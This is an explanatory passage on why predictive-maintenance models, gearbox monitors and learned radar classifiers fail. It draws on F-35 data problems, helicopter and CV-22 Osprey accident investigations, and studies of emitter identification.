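Armed forces have good reason to keep results from cognitive jammers secret, because an opponent who learned which radar modes a jammer could defeat would stop using those modes. The lack of public results is therefore only weak evidence that the jammers do not work. But secrecy would equally hide a failed programme, so before officials who fund or authorise these systems rely on them, they need to see the classified test records.

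## Why do maintenance predictions go wrong?

When failures are rare, even a fairly good detector can give mostly false warnings. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 gearboxes, two of which are about to fail, and a detector that catches 95% of failing gearboxes and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. On average it will give 1.9 true warnings and about 10 false ones, so mechanics who act on every warning will find nothing wrong with about five of every six gearboxes they remove.

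### Rare failures and misleading accuracy

If a share p of the parts is about to fail, and the detector flags a share c of those and a share f of the sound ones, then:

share of warnings that are true = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

In the example, 16% of the warnings are true. Catching every failing gearbox would raise that share only to 17%. To make half the warnings true, engineers would have to cut the share of sound gearboxes that the detector flags from 1% to 0.19%.

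Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, hides this problem. The detector classifies 99.0% of the gearboxes correctly, but a model that never predicts failure would classify 99.8% correctly and leave both failing gearboxes in service. That model would also meet the Marine Corps benchmark of 90%, if that benchmark refers to accuracy.

A detector looks better when failures are common in its test data. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses synthetic records of computer-controlled cutting machines, and 66 of the 2,000 machines in its test set fail. The table shows the example detector's results in both cases.

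| | Example fleet | Synthetic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Parts or machines about to fail | 2 of 1,000 | 66 of 2,000 |
| True warnings | 1.9 | 62.7 |
| False warnings | 10 | 19.3 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 16% | 76% |
| Accuracy of never predicting failure | 99.8% | 96.7% |

The same detector's warnings are correct three times out of four on the benchmark but one time in six in the fleet. The benchmark study also excludes random failures, which no sensor reading could predict.

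One aim of the F-35 fighter's health-monitoring system was to eliminate false alarms, according to a presentation published by the PHM Society (2009), a professional association for machine health monitoring. *F-35 JSF*, the Pentagon test office's assessment for fiscal year 2014, reported a false alarm every 0.23 flight hours, or about every 14 minutes, compared with a requirement of one in 50 hours for the mature aircraft. A year earlier, there had been one every 0.59 hours, so false alarms had become more frequent even as the share of detectable faults that the system caught rose from 73% to 81%. The system could not yet forecast failures, so these alarms were for faults supposedly already present. Maintainers responded with extra tests and inspections, which added to the work for each flight hour and reduced the number of flights.

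According to Fortune (2016), field tests showed at one point that about 80% of the problems reported by the F-35's logistics software were false alarms, which left maintainers with about four wasted checks for every useful one. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*, a congressman who had met F-35 maintainers called this an 80% false-positive rate. Statisticians use that term for the share of sound parts that a detector flags. The example detector has a false-positive rate of only 1%, although 84% of its warnings are false. So the F-35 figure does not show that the software misjudged most sound parts.

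### How repairs erase the evidence

A mechanic who replaces a part because of a warning never finds out whether it would have failed. The Cipher Brief, citing the Defense Department's Inspector General, reports that the Air Force produces monthly figures on how many parts personnel removed because of forecasts. These figures don't show how accurate the forecasts were, because false alarms raise them just as correct warnings do.

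The missing outcomes also damage the next model. Suppose 100 gearboxes show a certain vibration pattern, and 30 of them would fail within 50 flying hours if left in place. The first model learned this from old records, so it flags all 100 and mechanics remove them. The new records contain the pattern 100 times and no failures. If engineers label each removed gearbox "did not fail" and retrain the model on these records, it will stop flagging gearboxes with the pattern, and some of them will fail in flight.

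Labeling every removal a failure or discarding the removals is no better. In the first case, the model learns that the pattern always leads to failure, and in the second, it has no examples of the pattern. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a study of how to explain failure forecasts, warns that both shortcuts bias the estimates.

Survival analysis avoids both shortcuts. Its Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance that a part lasts beyond age t by multiplying the shares that survived each earlier failure:

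S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d is the number of parts that failed at a given age and n is the number still in service just before that age. Suppose ten gearboxes enter service and one fails at 500 hours, so nine-tenths survive. Mechanics remove four working gearboxes at 800 hours, leaving five. One of those fails at 1,000 hours, so four-fifths survive. The estimated chance of lasting beyond 1,000 hours is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

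*Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (Ganesaraman and Kulkarni, 2026) uses this method to learn how often to replace all the identical machines at a site, and proves that the chosen interval converges on the cheapest one as data accumulate. The proof suits a policy of replacing every machine on a fixed date. If mechanics instead remove the parts closest to failure, the estimate becomes too optimistic, like the average life calculated earlier. If the four gearboxes removed at 800 hours were all about to fail, only 40% of the ten would have lasted beyond 1,000 hours, not the estimated 72%.

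A trial can supply the missing outcomes. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni point out that a long replacement interval also reveals what shorter ones would have cost. But an operator who replaces a pump every 1,000 hours doesn't learn how pumps fare at 1,500. The operator could therefore lengthen the interval on a few aircraft, or leave some flagged pumps in place. If mechanics leave in place 10 of 100 flagged pumps, chosen at random, and three fail, the estimated failure rate for all 100 is 30%. With only ten pumps, though, one failure or five would not be surprising. Operators can't run this trial on parts whose failure could kill the crew, so engineers have to inspect those parts after removal or run them to failure on a test rig.

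### Wrong codes, missing entries and replaced sensors

A model can also learn from records that are wrong. In June 2013 the F-35 programme began classifying failures of nut plates, the bonded anchors that hold panel bolts, as maintenance damage instead of design failures. According to *F-35 JSF*, design failures in the F-35A's records had outnumbered maintenance damage by two to one in September 2012. By June 2013 maintenance damage was more than twice as common as design failures. A model trained on data from both periods would show a sudden rise in damage caused by mechanics. Defense-Aerospace's *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results* treats the reclassification as a way to improve the headline figures, although the test office acknowledged that real improvement and poor training could explain part of the shift.

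The programme also miscounted failures when it introduced improved parts. It had fitted a new horizontal tail actuator to about 30 of nearly 100 aircraft and stopped counting failures of the old one, but it went on counting the flight hours of the whole fleet. If the new actuators failed three times in 3,000 hours while the fleet flew 10,000, they would average 1,000 hours between failures, but the programme's method would give 3,333. A survival model trained on these figures would recommend leaving the actuator in place for far too long.

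Missing entries can make a model overestimate or underestimate the chance of failure. The gearbox in the earlier example has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the next 50 hours when it is new, and a 1.1% chance at 3,000 hours. If mechanics fit a new gearbox and nobody records it, the model assigns it the old one's age and recommends removing it. If they fit a used gearbox and lose its history, the model treats it as new.

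GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that inaccurate or missing data sometimes led the F-35's logistics software to ground aircraft that were ready to fly. Users at all five sites GAO visited said that electronic parts records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one site had between zero and 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019. Some squadron leaders flew the aircraft anyway when their maintainers knew the parts were sound. That was probably sensible in most cases, but a squadron that gets used to overriding the software may also override a correct warning.

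The records have improved in some respects. The share of F-35 spares that arrived ready to install, with a valid electronic log where one was required, rose from 68% in September 2020 to 85% in November 2021, according to programme officials quoted by Defense Daily. But GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) lists deficiencies that earlier reviews found, including many data elements missing from the official property system. The Defense Department did not know how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were, and a forecast that a squadron will need a certain part is of limited use if planners can't locate that part.

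Even a correct repair can distort the data. Suppose a mechanic replaces a gearbox's accelerometer with one that reads 20% high. The measured RMS vibration rises by 20%, and a model may misclassify the increase as wear. Kurtosis stays the same, so a model that uses both measures might avoid the error. Engineers could also correct for the difference if the mechanic recorded the replacement.

### Different aircraft and different missions

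A model trained on one aircraft may predict poorly for another, even if its training records are perfect. Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, studied this problem in compressors that supply cabin air on commercial aircraft. They trained a model on two compressors from one aircraft, which had served about 6,300 and 6,900 hours, and tested it on three other compressors. The table gives the average error in predicted remaining life, in flight hours. The adapted models first estimate each compressor's total life from its early readings.

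| Compressor tested | Total life | Original model | Same model, adapted | Gaussian process model, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 | 128 | 245 | 128 |
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,222 | 1,237 |
| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 1,149 | 761 |

The original model's error was 15 times as large on the third compressor as on the first. The researchers attribute most of the lost accuracy to differences in the compressors' lifespans. The model represented how far a compressor was through its life with a repeating mathematical pattern fitted to the two training compressors. One compressor lasted 11,300 hours, longer than any in the training data. Adapting the model reduced its error on the long-lived compressors but nearly doubled it on the compressor that already matched the training data.

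A wider test gave a similar result. The researchers held out each of 18 compressors in turn and trained on the other 17. The original model's average error was 1,276 hours, so even 17 life histories did not make it reliable. The adapted Gaussian process model's average error was 412 hours, about two-thirds lower, although for one compressor adaptation raised the error from 734 hours to 877.

These figures probably overstate the accuracy of all the models. Each model predicted the fraction of life remaining, and the researchers converted it to hours using the compressor's actual total life, which nobody knows while the compressor is still in service. A maintainer would have to use the estimated life instead, and for one compressor that estimate was 21%, or about 2,000 hours, too high. The 18 histories ended in planned removals, so "remaining life" in this study means the time until the operator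 took the compressor off, which depends on the airline's maintenance policy as well as on wear.

A change of mission can have the same effect as a change of aircraft. The best indicator in the compressor study was surge margin, which measures how far the compressor is from unstable airflow. It falls as the blades wear, but also when the aircraft climbs or cruises at high compressor speed, and ordinary flying changes it about as much as thousands of hours of wear. If a squadron began to spend more time climbing, its compressors would suddenly appear more worn than they were. Zhang, Prakash and Tang reduce the problem by comparing only readings taken under similar conditions, but a squadron on a new kind of mission may have few comparable readings.

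Predictions based on flying hours can also go wrong when flight lengths change. Suppose a landing-gear part lasts about 2,000 landings. A model trained on flights averaging four hours will predict a life of about 8,000 flying hours, but if the unit switches to one-hour flights, the part will wear out after about 2,000 hours. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a study of military uses of AI, argues that an enemy is likely to cause changes of this kind, that a model trained only on past events will then need retraining, and that the retraining could disrupt operations. The wartime changes in demand for spares discussed earlier also make prediction harder.

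### Tampering with readings or records

An opponent or an insider might also alter the data to keep a failing part in service or to ground airworthy aircraft. The simplest method is to change a record, for example by deleting a fault report or reducing a part's recorded hours. Altering sensor readings is harder, but small changes can have a large effect if they all shift the model's prediction in the same direction.

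Suppose a model adds up 100 indicators, each with a weight of 0.2. Random errors of 0.05 in the indicators mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by about 0.1. If someone instead moves every indicator by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 1, though an engineer looking at any one indicator would see nothing unusual. In a logistic model, that drop lowers a predicted 10% chance of failure to about 4%.

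*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) tested the effect of small, deliberate changes to the inputs of neural networks that forecast from several streams of readings. The researchers used two standard methods to calculate which changes would most increase the error. The forecasts got worse, although the changes were barely visible when plotted. To show that the attacks also worked on other data, they repeated the experiment with a model that predicted the remaining useful life of computer hard disks from the disks' records.

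The experiment gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model, which an outsider would rarely have. The attacks also aimed only to make the forecasts less accurate, whereas an attacker hiding a failing gearbox would need the model to give a particular wrong answer. The results therefore show that forecasting models can be fragile, but not that anyone has deceived a military one. One defence is to train the model on altered readings as well as genuine ones, which works best when the defender has correctly guessed how the attacker will alter them.

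Tampering, such as deleting an entry, would also be hard to notice where hundreds of records already contain ordinary mistakes. For the F-35's official property system, GAO reports that managers could not show how they had set up and tested the controls meant to keep data entry accurate.

### Scarce spares and errors that a whole fleet shares

Every false alarm that leads to a removal uses a spare. Suppose the example detector checks the fleet once a month with the same results each time, and a depot needs two months to inspect a removed gearbox and return it. Mechanics remove about 12 gearboxes a month, so about 24 are at the depot at any time, 20 of them sound. If the service owns only 20 spare gearboxes, false alarms alone are enough to use up the stock, and an aircraft with a failing gearbox may have to wait for a replacement.

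Officials told GAO that predictive maintenance may increase demand for parts in the short term, because units ask for a replacement before they have a broken part to send for overhaul. Buying more parts can take from days to years. Air Force officials said a lack of spares had already limited predictive maintenance on the B-1 bomber.

The F-35 has even less room for needless removals. US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021 but only 44% of the time in 2025, and GAO names parts shortages among the causes. A contractor's study identified 48 parts that suppliers could not make fast enough to meet demand. GAO does not blame false alarms for the decline, but needlessly removing one of those 48 parts could ground an aircraft for a long time. The extra work could also damage the aircraft. Maintainers told the test office in 2014 that some F-35 components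 were so awkwardly placed that they might damage a neighbouring part while replacing one.

Planners can stock spares for false alarms that occur independently. If there are 10 a month on average, there will be more than 20 in only about one month in 600. But when every aircraft uses the same model, one mistake can affect them all. Suppose a software update raises the vibration readings slightly and pushes healthy gearboxes on 300 aircraft over the alarm threshold on the same day. No reasonable stock of spares would cover that, and commanders would have to choose between grounding all 300 aircraft and ignoring the model's warnings, including any that are correct.

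The F-35 had a similar problem on a smaller scale. An official test report quoted by Gizmodo found that new aircraft software and new versions of hardware tended to cause new false alarms. Engineers had written filters to remove false alarms, but the filters lagged behind the updates. A service can limit the damage by installing an update on a few aircraft first and comparing their warnings with the rest of the fleet's.

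### Schedules and mechanics also make mistakes

Supporters of predictive maintenance can fairly reply that its errors should be judged against those of existing practice. Suppose each of the 1,000 gearboxes flies 25 hours a month and mechanics replace it after 2,000 hours. They will remove 12 or 13 gearboxes a month, nearly all of them sound. The example detector also leads to about 12 removals a month, but these include almost every gearbox that is about to fail. A detector whose warnings are mostly false may therefore waste no more parts than the schedule it replaces.

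Whether the schedule or the detector is safer depends on how the gearboxes fail. If failures have little to do with age, the schedule prevents almost none of them and the detector is much better. If nearly all failures come after 2,000 hours, the schedule prevents them without any detection. A schedule also gives depots a steady workload they can plan for, but a wrong interval in a maintenance manual affects the whole fleet, just as a wrong model does.

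People and simpler devices miss things too. Marine Corps officials told GAO that condition monitoring on a truck had revealed a critical fault that should have triggered a dashboard warning light but did not. On a B-1 bomber, data analysis located a shorted wire that maintainers had been unable to find. Officials chose these examples because they were successes, so they do not establish how often monitoring outperforms a mechanic. F-35 officials told GAO that the programme had underestimated how many spares it needed, and that maintainers ordered more parts only after running out, although they had data they could have used to predict the best time to order.

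A fair trial would give the existing method the same data as the model, because better data accounted for much of the gain in RAND's study of A-10C spares. For gearboxes, a service could adjust the replacement interval using the same inspection findings used to train the detector. It could then compare failures and needless removals per 1,000 flying hours under each method.

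## What do gearbox accidents show about relying on a monitor?

The Apache gearbox warning was useful because the fault produced a reading, someone saw it in time, and the Army acted on it. In each of three fatal accidents between 2009 and 2023, at least one of those steps failed. The crews and mechanics depended on instruments to find a fault inside a closed gearbox, as they would depend on a learned model. But the accidents involved condition monitoring, mainly vibration sensors and magnetic detectors for metal in the oil, and are not evidence that learned models fail.

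Relying on a monitor can fail in three ways. The damage may produce nothing that the sensors can detect. A sensor may record a signal, but nobody who can act on it sees it in time. Or someone may receive a warning and decide it is unimportant.

### A crack that shed little metal

On 29 April 2016, an Airbus EC225 helicopter was carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen when its main rotor came off at 2,000 feet. All 13 people aboard died. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), a fatigue crack in one gear of the main gearbox caused the accident, and the crew had no warning.

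The gear was one of eight planet gears, which roll between a central gear and a fixed outer ring. Each planet gear turns on rollers, so its inner surface is also the track of a bearing. Debris probably scratched a roller, which then left tiny pits in the track, and a crack started from one of them. Such cracks usually turn back towards the surface and release flakes of steel, a process called spalling. This crack grew deeper instead, and compression in the steel's hardened outer layer probably stopped its branches from reaching the surface. The crack then turned into the rim and cut through the gear, which jammed the gearbox and broke it apart. The investigators do not fully understand why the crack grew this way.

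The monitoring depended on the steel flakes, which magnetic plugs collected from the oil. A cockpit warning came on if particles bridged a gap of 2.28 millimetres. Mechanics also inspected the plugs every 50 flying hours, and had to remove the gearbox if they collected more than 50 square millimetres of metal in total or a single particle above a certain size. The failing gear shed 28 square millimetres before it broke up.

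The plugs would have missed most of even that amount. In a test that Airbus had only just finished, they detected 12% of the debris from this part of the gearbox. At that rate, they would have caught about 3 square millimetres, and the gear would have needed to shed more than 400 for the plugs to collect enough to reach the limit for total debris. Mechanics inspected the plugs six times after installing the gearbox, most recently about 15 flying hours before the accident, and found nothing.

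The vibration system recorded nothing abnormal either, and as designed it could not detect a fatigue fracture in these planet gears. Jarvis and Sleight (2011), in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, a British investigation of an earlier accident, explain why a planet gear's bearings are hard to monitor. A bearing's vibration is weak and fades with distance, and a planet gear's bearing keeps moving relative to a sensor on the casing. Engineers also cannot clean up the signal by averaging it over turns of the shaft, as they can for a gear.

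Airbus had rated a broken planet gear "extremely improbable" in its safety analysis for the EC225. Its engineers expected a damaged bearing to shed plenty of metal well before the gear broke. Both monitoring systems apparently worked as designed, but the designers had not anticipated this kind of crack.

### The particle found in 2009

The accident that Jarvis and Sleight investigated killed all 16 people aboard a Super Puma, registered G-REDL, off Scotland on 1 April 2009. The helicopter's gearbox was nearly identical to the EC225's, and a fatigue crack had broken the same kind of planet gear, but this time there had been a warning.

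On 25 March, 36 flying hours before the accident, an engineer found a steel particle measuring 2.88 by 0.8 millimetres on the magnetic plug beside the planet gears. The maintenance manual required the engineers to open that part of the gearbox and look for more debris, but they did not consult the page with this instruction. They had asked the manufacturer for advice and believed its reply covered everything they had to do. The manufacturer's staff thought the particle had come from a different part of the gearbox, where the manual required other checks. The two sides later gave conflicting accounts of their telephone calls.

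The engineers concluded that the particle was silver or cadmium plating, which the manual classed as unimportant, and cancelled a plan to replace the gearbox. Laboratory tests after the accident showed that the particle had come from the failed gear.

The engineers continued to inspect the plugs each time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen over the next 31 flying hours, and found no more particles. This was less reassuring than it seemed. If a damaged gear sheds five more particles and a plug has a 12% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all five is 0.88⁵, or 53%. A ring of magnets below G-REDL's planet gears, meant to keep debris out of the rest of the gearbox, also made particles less likely to reach another detector.

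On 24 March, the helicopter also recorded 667 warnings from the same plug, but the ground computer displayed no alert because the data card had not shut down correctly. Jarvis and Sleight could not explain why the system recorded so many, and a recording fault may have caused some or all of them. Even so, an alert that evening would have given the engineers a reason to start looking a day earlier.

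### Why the changes after 2009 did not prevent the 2016 accident

After the G-REDL accident, the European regulator ordered operators to remove the ring of magnets and inspect the plugs more often. Airbus, then called Eurocopter, added colour pictures of different particles to its instructions. The helicopter's operator began to require written confirmation of technical advice given by telephone. These were sensible responses to a warning that had been discounted, but they could not help when mechanics found no particles.

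Airbus regarded the accident mainly as a maintenance error. Jarvis and Sleight had also raised the possibility that a crack had started inside the steel and stayed undetectable until it reached the surface. They recommended research into better ways to detect damage to planet gear bearings, and Accident Investigation Board Norway had to make much the same recommendation seven years later. Airbus did start a test to study how the damage grew, but delays kept the results from being analysed until 2016, so the finding that the plugs caught only 12% of the debris came too late.

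Scrapped gears could have provided more evidence. Fewer than one in ten of these planet gears reached their intended operating life, because inspectors rejected the rest for dents, corrosion or pitting. Between the two accidents, Airbus did not cut open any of the gears it scrapped during overhaul, so nobody knows whether some contained hidden cracks. A gear removed in 2005 had a hidden crack that the first laboratory examination missed.

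After the 2016 accident, Airbus withdrew the planet gears with one supplier's bearings, which had higher contact stresses. It also introduced a plug that catches about 50% of the debris, and cut the remaining gears' service life to 1,100 flying hours, from an original limit of 4,400 on the EC225. The gearbox in the accident had flown 1,340 hours, so the new limit would have removed the gear 240 hours before it broke, whether or not anyone had detected the crack. But a gear can start to fail before it reaches the limit. In 2011, mechanics found particles from a planet gear that was already flaking after 669 hours, although the crew had seen no indication of them and the vibration system had not detected them.

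Airbus estimated that, with the new measures, a planet gear would break without prior detection about four times in a billion flying hours. The estimate drew on experience with an older helicopter that has a different arrangement of planet gears. Accident Investigation Board Norway points out that without that experience the estimate would be 28 in a billion, more than six times as high. Both figures are small, but they differ only because of a judgement about which past flights are relevant.

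### Chip warnings on an Osprey

On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force CV-22 Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. The Air Force's investigators concluded that a gear had broken up inside the left proprotor gearbox, which carries power from an engine to one of the aircraft's tilting rotors. They believed a crack had probably started the failure, but could not find its origin.

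The gearbox had a detector that attracted metal chips and burned off small ones with an electric current. The crew then received a "chip burn" message. The table takes its timings from *Deadly Delay*, an account of the Air Force report by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, and compares the instructions in force that day with those introduced afterwards.

| Local time | Cockpit message or event | Instruction at the time | Instruction under the later rules |
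|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | First chip burn | None to land | Land as soon as practical |
| 23 seconds later | Second chip burn | None to land | Land as soon as possible |
| About 14:03 | Third chip burn | Land as soon as practical | Land as soon as possible |
| 14:09 and 14:18 | Fourth and fifth chip burns | Land as soon as practical | Land as soon as possible |
| 14:21 | Chips that the detector could not burn off | Land as soon as possible | Land as soon as possible |
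| About 14:37 | Chip detector failure | Land as soon as possible | Land as soon as possible |
| Just before 14:40 | Gearbox fails | – | – |

At the third chip burn, the aircraft was about 10 miles from the nearest suitable airfield. The instruction to "land as soon as practical" still left the decision to the pilot. He looked for other signs of trouble, such as a hot gearbox, and found none. He chose to continue about 300 nautical miles over water to Okinawa. He was also leading the airborne part of an exercise that he had spent months planning.

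After the 14:21 warning, the pilot diverted to Yakushima, about 60 miles away, although a closer runway was 36 nautical miles away. As the aircraft approached, air traffic controllers asked the crew to wait for another aircraft to take off, and they agreed even though they had confirmed they had an emergency. Then the message about the detector's failure appeared. According to ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot’s decision*, the pilot told the crew he was no longer worried, because he took the message to mean that a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who led the investigation, said the detector had in fact collected so many chips that it could not keep up.

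The Air Force found that the pilot's decisions contributed to the crash. Aerossurance argues that this judgement relies too much on hindsight, and the crew's experience supports that criticism. According to press accounts of the cockpit recording, one crew member recalled an earlier flight with more than 100 chip burns in about 15 minutes and no other detectable problem. The crew had often heard of chip burns that had no serious consequences, and may never have heard of one that preceded the loss of an aircraft.

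The office in charge of the Osprey knew more about the danger than the crew did. Its safety assessments rated an internal gearbox failure as "remote" or "improbable", but also found that one could destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard. The office did not always pass these findings to the services, and did not change how crews trained to respond to gearbox warnings. At 14:21 the pilot still had a clear instruction to land as soon as possible, so better information might not have changed every decision he made. But it could have made a difference at 14:03, when the rules left the choice to him and an airfield was close by.

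Under the later rules, the pilot would have received the instruction to land as soon as possible about half an hour earlier than he did that day, and almost 50 minutes before the gearbox failed. But the rules will also lead crews to abandon more flights because of harmless chips.

### Vibration data that the crew could not see

The Osprey also recorded vibration, but crews could download the data only after landing. The published accounts disagree about when the recordings first showed a problem:

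| Account | When vibration rose | Approximate time before the gearbox failed |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Five minutes before the first chip burn, in a driveshaft, and then in one of the gears | 55 minutes |
| An unpublished Marine Corps report, according to Military.com | Tenfold rise after the first chip burn | Up to 50 minutes |
| The Air Force report, according to Aerossurance | The last five minutes of the flight | 5 minutes |

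Aerossurance also relays the Military.com account but doubts it, because a sudden jump followed by steady vibration does not fit the way the gearbox failed. The disagreement matters because the usefulness of a cockpit display would have depended on how much notice it gave. With 50 minutes' notice, the crew, who were looking for a second sign of trouble, would have had one while still near mainland Japan. With five minutes' notice, they would already have been approaching Yakushima, and the display might at most have persuaded them not to wait for the other aircraft.

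When the Air Force released its findings in August 2024, the programme office was working on a system to show pilots vibration data during flight. Aerossurance reported that the Navy's aviation command did not expect a technical fix until 2026. An alarm threshold low enough to catch a failing gear early might also lead crews to discount the display, as they had discounted chip burns.

### Flaws in new gears

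On 20 November 2024, another CV-22's left proprotor gearbox failed near Melrose Air Force Range in New Mexico, but nobody was hurt. Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC releases CV-22B Accident Investigation Board report* attributes the failure to an inclusion, a speck of foreign material, in a gear's steel and to the gear's poor design. A different part broke in the earlier crash off Japan, but an unpublished safety report on that crash also named an inclusion as the most likely cause, according to press accounts.

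Testing a new gearbox may not reveal such a flaw. Aerossurance quotes a safety assessment of a gear that completed its first test run at the factory and would have gone into an aircraft if there had not been a fire there in 2020. After the fire, engineers took the gearbox apart and later tested it again, and the gear failed.

According to a press report that Aerossurance summarises, inclusions had damaged 20 Osprey gears in 800,000 flying hours. Some of the gears shed chips that the detectors caught. Engineers think the weakness tends to appear early in a gear's life, so in December 2024 the Navy's aviation command had maintainers check each gearbox's flying hours and applied stricter limits to those with fewer hours. A model that assumed risk always rises with age would recommend replacing gearboxes that had already survived the dangerous early period with new ones.

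### Would a learned model have helped?

The G-REDL helicopter accident is evidence that a gear can break without a warning signal in the vibration data. The UK Civil Aviation Authority had paid GE Aviation to develop software that detects anomalies in gearbox vibration, trained on a fleet of healthy helicopters. In trials, it found faults that fixed limits had missed. Jarvis and Sleight report that when GE applied the same method to G-REDL's records, it found no anomaly related to the planet gear that broke, because the data for that gear were well within the normal range.

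This was an imperfect test of the software because the monitoring system used incorrect rotation speeds, which made some bearing indicators invalid, and took no readings from the planet gear's stage in the last minutes of the flight. But a review of other helicopters of the same type with flaking planet gears also found no change in vibration, though the same error may have affected those records. If cracked and healthy gears produce the same readings, no model can use those readings to distinguish them, however many examples it is trained on.

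New measurements could change that. Researchers at Cranfield University found that sensors inside a gearbox detected damage better than sensors on the casing, although their data were limited and the equipment was unsuitable for regular use. Laboratories can also check oil samples for microscopic metal particles. After a similar gearbox failure killed 12 people in Brunei in 1980, analysts applied the Royal Air Force's methods to old samples and found that the methods could have given timely warning. However, that gear had been flaking heavily for weeks, and mechanics had misread the limit on debris because they were unfamiliar with a metric unit. Accident Investigation Board Norway thinks oil analysis deserves further research but lacks the evidence to judge whether it would have detected the 2016 crack. A learned model might help to combine such measurements, once someone has shown that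 they contain a signal.

When a warning signal doesn't reach anyone who can act on it, the priority is to deliver the data. A model on a ground computer could not have helped the Osprey's crew, because their data never left the aircraft. Even on board, a model might have added little, because a fixed threshold can detect a tenfold rise in vibration. On G-REDL, a simple check for an incorrectly closed data card would have dealt with the missing alert.

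A learned model seems most useful where crews discount warnings, but it could also lead them to discount warnings more. Suppose that crews received three chip burns on each of 1,000 flights, and the gearbox failed on one of those flights. A calibrated model would estimate a 0.1% chance of failure for the next crew in the same situation. If landing early costs $50,000 and losing the aircraft and crew costs $100 million, the crew should land whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.05%. They should therefore land at 0.1%, even though the gearbox would last on 999 of 1,000 such flights. But a crew shown only "0.1%" might reasonably feel reassured, especially after several false alarms.

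The model could also learn the wrong pattern. The fatal flight had five chip burns in 28 minutes, while the crew member's earlier flight had more than 100 in about 15 minutes. If the model used only the number of burns and most of its examples came from harmless flights like the earlier one, it might rate the fatal flight as safer. To avoid this, engineers would need to record the size, shape and composition of the chips, and open enough gearboxes to learn which chips came from failing gears. The services could introduce the new landing rules immediately, without any of this work.

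The Accident Investigation Board Norway doubts that engineers can design a monitor that detects every internal gearbox failure early enough. It recommends that regulators instead require gearboxes in which no internal failure leads to catastrophe, for example because other parts can carry the load until mechanics find the damage. Airbus could not add backup parts like these to the EC225 by changing its software. Until someone redesigns the gearbox, operators have to replace its planet gears on a schedule, even if no onboard monitor has detected damage.

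## Why do learned signal classifiers and jammers go wrong?

Most learned classifiers have to choose among the types of signal in their training data, even when the true source is none of them. Suppose the aircrew near the defended coast pick up pulses from a new harbour radar. Their classifier was trained on only three types: a missile battery's radar, an air traffic control radar and a ship's navigation radar. The network gives the pulses scores of 4, 1 and 0, which the softmax formula converts to probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The crew see a 94% chance of a missile battery, although the pulses come from the harbour radar.

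The formula uses only the differences between the scores. If the pulses had looked unlike all three types and the network had given scores of −6, −9 and −10, the probabilities would still be 94%, 5% and 2%. The 94% means only that the pulses look more like a missile battery's radar than like either of the other two types.

*Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) argues that assuming all signal types are known in advance is unrealistic, because there are so many possible types and intruders may transmit in the area. Raising the confidence threshold may not help because, as *C²T-OpenMax* (2026) notes, confidence can stay high for unknown transmitters. Engineers also can't train a fourth category called "unknown" in the usual way, because they have few or no labelled examples of unknown emitters, as *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised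 Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) points out. They can add a test that makes the system abstain when a signal looks unfamiliar, but such tests also make errors. This weakness matters because unfamiliar signals are the main reason for putting a learned system on the aircraft.

### How the path and the receiver change a signal

A known transmitter can also look unfamiliar. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, describe a received signal as the result of several changes in a row. In simplified form:

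r = G(H(T(x))) + noise

x is the signal the designer intended, T is the effect of the transmitter's hardware, H is the effect of the path through the air, and G is the effect of the receiver's hardware. The classifier works only with the received signal, r. If all the recordings of one radar came over the same path to the same receiver, a model may learn H or G and treat it as part of the radar.

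Suppose a radar sends a 10-microsecond pulse at 10 gigahertz, and a cliff reflects a copy of it towards the aircraft. The copy has half the amplitude of the direct signal and travels 300 metres further, so it arrives a microsecond later. The receiver records an 11-microsecond pulse, and the two signals overlap for 9 of those microseconds. During the overlap, the amplitude is 1.5 times that of the direct signal if the peaks coincide and 0.5 times if peaks meet troughs, which is a ninefold difference in power. The wavelength is 3 centimetres, so lengthening the reflected path by 1.5 centimetres is enough to switch from one case to the other.

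Motion also changes the signal. An aircraft flying towards the radar at 300 metres a second measures a frequency 10 kilohertz too high, or one part in a million. This hardly matters for recognising a type of radar, but it can matter for specific emitter identification, in which a system tries to distinguish individual transmitters, even of the same model, by small hardware imperfections such as a slight error in frequency.

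Armed forces could use specific emitter identification to follow one missile battery as it moves, or to tell a real radar from a copy. Most of the experiments on changing conditions study this task, usually with civilian radios. These experiments are a severe test because two radios of the same model differ much less than two types of radar do.

### Accuracy on another day or with another receiver

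In *Exposing the Fingerprint*, Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to distinguish 20 radios with nominally identical circuits, all sending the same Wi-Fi message. They tested the networks on signals from the same day as the training data and from a different day. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Connection between radios and receiver | Accuracy on the same day | Accuracy on another day |
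|---|---|---|
| A separate antenna for each radio | Close to 100% | 5% |
| One antenna, which the radios took turns using | 83% | 9% |
| A cable | 87% | 30% |

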